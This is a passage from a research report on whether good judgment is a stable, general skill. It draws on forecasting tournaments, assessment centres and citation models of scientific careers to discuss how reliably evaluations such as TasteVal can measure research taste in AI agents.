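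Repeating each type of exercise would help to settle this. If candidates did two group discussions and two presentations, with different topics and assessors each time, skill at presenting would show up in both presentations, while a lucky day or a generous assessor would affect only one.

*How Different Indicator-Dimension Ratios in Assessment Center Ratings Affect Evidence* cites studies in which adding these ratings to intelligence and personality tests improves predictions of job performance. The ratings could do this without measuring the named traits, as long as people who do well overall in the exercises also tend to do well on the job.

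Benchmarks for research agents could easily repeat this problem. Suppose a judge reads the log of one project and rates the agent's experimental design, interpretation and sense of when to stop. High correlations among the three ratings might only mean that the project went well. Campbell and Fiske's test would require ratings from several projects.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments that score predictions of world events provide the best evidence that people have a stable, fairly general skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people over two years of a tournament funded by US intelligence. The average participant answered 121 of the 199 questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Since participants chose which questions to answer, Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast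 with other people's forecasts on the same question.

The 100 most accurate and 100 least accurate forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. Overall scores had an internal consistency (a form of reliability) of 0.88. People who did well on one region of the world, question format or length of forecast also tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation.

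This looks like the opposite of case specificity, but the number of questions explains a lot of the contrast. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards, with 121 questions and a reliability of 0.88, gives the average correlation between two single questions:

$$\frac{0.88}{121 - 120 \times 0.88} \approx 0.06$$

That is even lower than the 0.1 assumed for medical cases. A forecaster's accuracy on one question tells us almost nothing about their accuracy on the next, but their average over a hundred questions is a good measure of their skill. Researchers who gave each forecaster only five questions would probably have concluded that forecasting skill doesn't exist.

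A forecaster's scores can be stable for reasons other than personal ability. Working in a team correlated with accuracy at 0.30, and people who were in teams in the first year stayed in them for the second, so some of the consistency comes from their circumstances. The tournament's organisers also moved the top 2% each year into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate for two years in a row. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), citing a book by the tournament's co-leader Philip Tetlock, gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status. However, superforecasters also had better teammates once they joined the elite teams.

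*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), a reanalysis, finds that the benefits of teams and training shrink, disappear or even reverse when it controls for other influences on the scores. It also finds that strategic ways of responding distinguish superforecasters from everyone else, which makes it hard to say what their skill consists of. For example, forecasts get more accurate as a question's deadline approaches, so someone who answers late can look more skilled than someone who answers early.

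Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, adjusted for timing in data from a later tournament. Past accuracy still predicted future accuracy, and as results accumulated, it became a better predictor than intelligence tests and other measures taken beforehand. Some stable differences between forecasters therefore seem to remain after this adjustment.

### Forecasting skill outside geopolitics

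In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied nearly the same question in people that this report addresses for AI agents. They gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates a set of non-forecasting tasks. Some tasks measured how precisely people interpreted words such as "likely", or how far apart they placed "almost impossible" and "almost certain". In others, participants solved probability problems or had to choose informative evidence.

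The superforecasters came first or tied for first on nearly every measure, but the measures correlated with one another at only 0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20. Mellers and colleagues combined the measures into one score per survey, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other, or 0.73 and 0.84 after correction for measurement error. They conclude that good judgment may be more unified than people had thought.

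The correction partly assumes that conclusion. It relies on the combined score's internal consistency, which the published figures imply was about 0.40 and 0.51. Internal consistency can be low because the tasks are noisy or because they reliably measure different things, but the correction attributes all the inconsistency to noise. If the tasks measure several skills, the true correlations are closer to the uncorrected ones. Comparing an elite group with undergraduates also makes correlations larger than they would be among similar people.

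Specific knowledge explains some of the superforecasters' advantage. On a problem about breast cancer screening, 40% of them gave the right answer, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. But among people who got such problems wrong, the superforecasters' errors were usually no smaller than anyone else's. More of them evidently knew the rule for updating probabilities, which isn't the same as having better general judgment.

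A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had mixed results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions with known answers, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture. Superforecasters did about as well as specialists forecasting in their own fields, which suggests that superforecasters' skill carries over to new subjects. But on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. This is weak evidence of a gap in skill, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could have skewed all four forecasts.

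The strongest evidence that forecasting is a distinct ability comes from *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Scores on this one-hour test explain 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. Its measures of Bayesian reasoning and attention to base rates (how often something usually happens) predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The test includes some real forecasting questions, so part of the correlation between scores and accuracy may come from the shared format. The test is also narrower than research judgment because it doesn't measure the ability to decide which questions are worth asking.

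### Luck and ability in scientific careers

Choosing questions is part of a scientist's job, and citations leave a long record of the results. Sinatra and colleagues proposed a simple model of that record in 2016, which Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, extended to films, music and books. The impact of a work is the product of two numbers:

$$c_{i\alpha} = Q_i\, p_{i\alpha}$$

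Here $c_{i\alpha}$ is the number of citations that scientist $i$'s paper $\alpha$ gets in ten years. $Q_i$ stays the same throughout the scientist's career, while $p_{i\alpha}$ is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that everyone in the field shares. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating $Q$ from a list of papers:

$$Q_i = e^{\langle \log c_{i\alpha} \rangle - \mu_p}$$

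The angle brackets mean an average over the scientist's papers, and $\mu_p$ is the average of $\log p$ in the field. For example, a scientist whose three papers have 5, 20 and 80 citations has a geometric mean of 20. If the typical value of luck, $p$, in the field is 10, then $Q$ is 2, and the three papers had luck of 2.5, 10 and 40. The paper with 80 citations was unusually lucky, so a scientist's biggest success is a poor guide to $Q$. Estimating $Q$ takes an average over many papers, just as estimating skill with medical cases or forecasts takes an average over many attempts.

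According to Sinatra and colleagues, a model based on luck alone fails because some scientists repeatedly produce highly cited papers. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, objects that they ignored earlier work on chance in citations. Studies of how misprints spread suggest that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Copying can turn a small early lead into thousands of citations, even if the paper is no better than others. That explains why a few papers are cited far more than the rest, but not by itself why the same people keep writing them. It might explain this too if readers of one famous paper look for the author's other papers. The luck of one paper would then affect the next, and the model would be wrong to treat each paper's luck as independent.

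It is also unclear whether $Q$ is constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes a rival model in which people have periods of unusually high impact. This model reproduces all of the $Q$ model's predictions about differences between scientists, so the accuracy of those predictions can't show that $Q$ is constant.

$Q$ also includes anything that affects all of a scientist's papers, which is a bigger difficulty for using it to measure research judgment. If two scientists choose equally good projects, but one has a rich laboratory that doubles the citations of every paper, the formula gives that scientist exactly twice the $Q$. Technical skill, good collaborators and a famous name would also raise $Q$. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argues that a high $Q$ reflects a talent for marketing more than a talent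 for producing better work. The model can't be used to refute this, because it represents everything about the person with one number. A funder that awarded grants by lottery could at least measure how much money contributes to $Q$.

### People and AI models

Adding tasks makes a test more reliable for AI models, just as it does for people. If models' results on any two research tasks correlated at only 0.1, TasteVal's eight tasks would give a reliability of 0.47. The real correlation is probably higher, because TasteVal includes models of very different strengths, and a wide range of ability raises the correlations between tasks. At TasteVal's average costs, a longer test of 36 tasks would cost about $10,000 with Opus 5.5, compared with about $330,000 with human experts.

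Researchers can also run a model repeatedly to separate noise from real strengths on particular tasks, a distinction the medical exams left unclear. A student who sees the same question twice remembers it, but a model can start again with no memory of its earlier attempt.

Testing a thousand copies of Opus 5.5 would measure that model's average very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether models that forecast well also design good experiments. Answering that requires comparing different models, as the forecasting study compared 743 different people.

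TasteVal's shared budget and Coder already remove some of the differences that $Q$ mixes together, though not differences in knowledge.

Of the findings on humans, those on stability are the least likely to apply to AI agents. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that training made tournament forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate each year, and even that benefit is now disputed. About two hours of training on decision forks, however, made a small model much better at similar questions. A one-hour test can predict a person's accuracy for months partly because few people have practised on thousands of questions in its format. An AI developer can give a model that practice in an afternoon, and the test might then no longer predict how well the model does on anything else.
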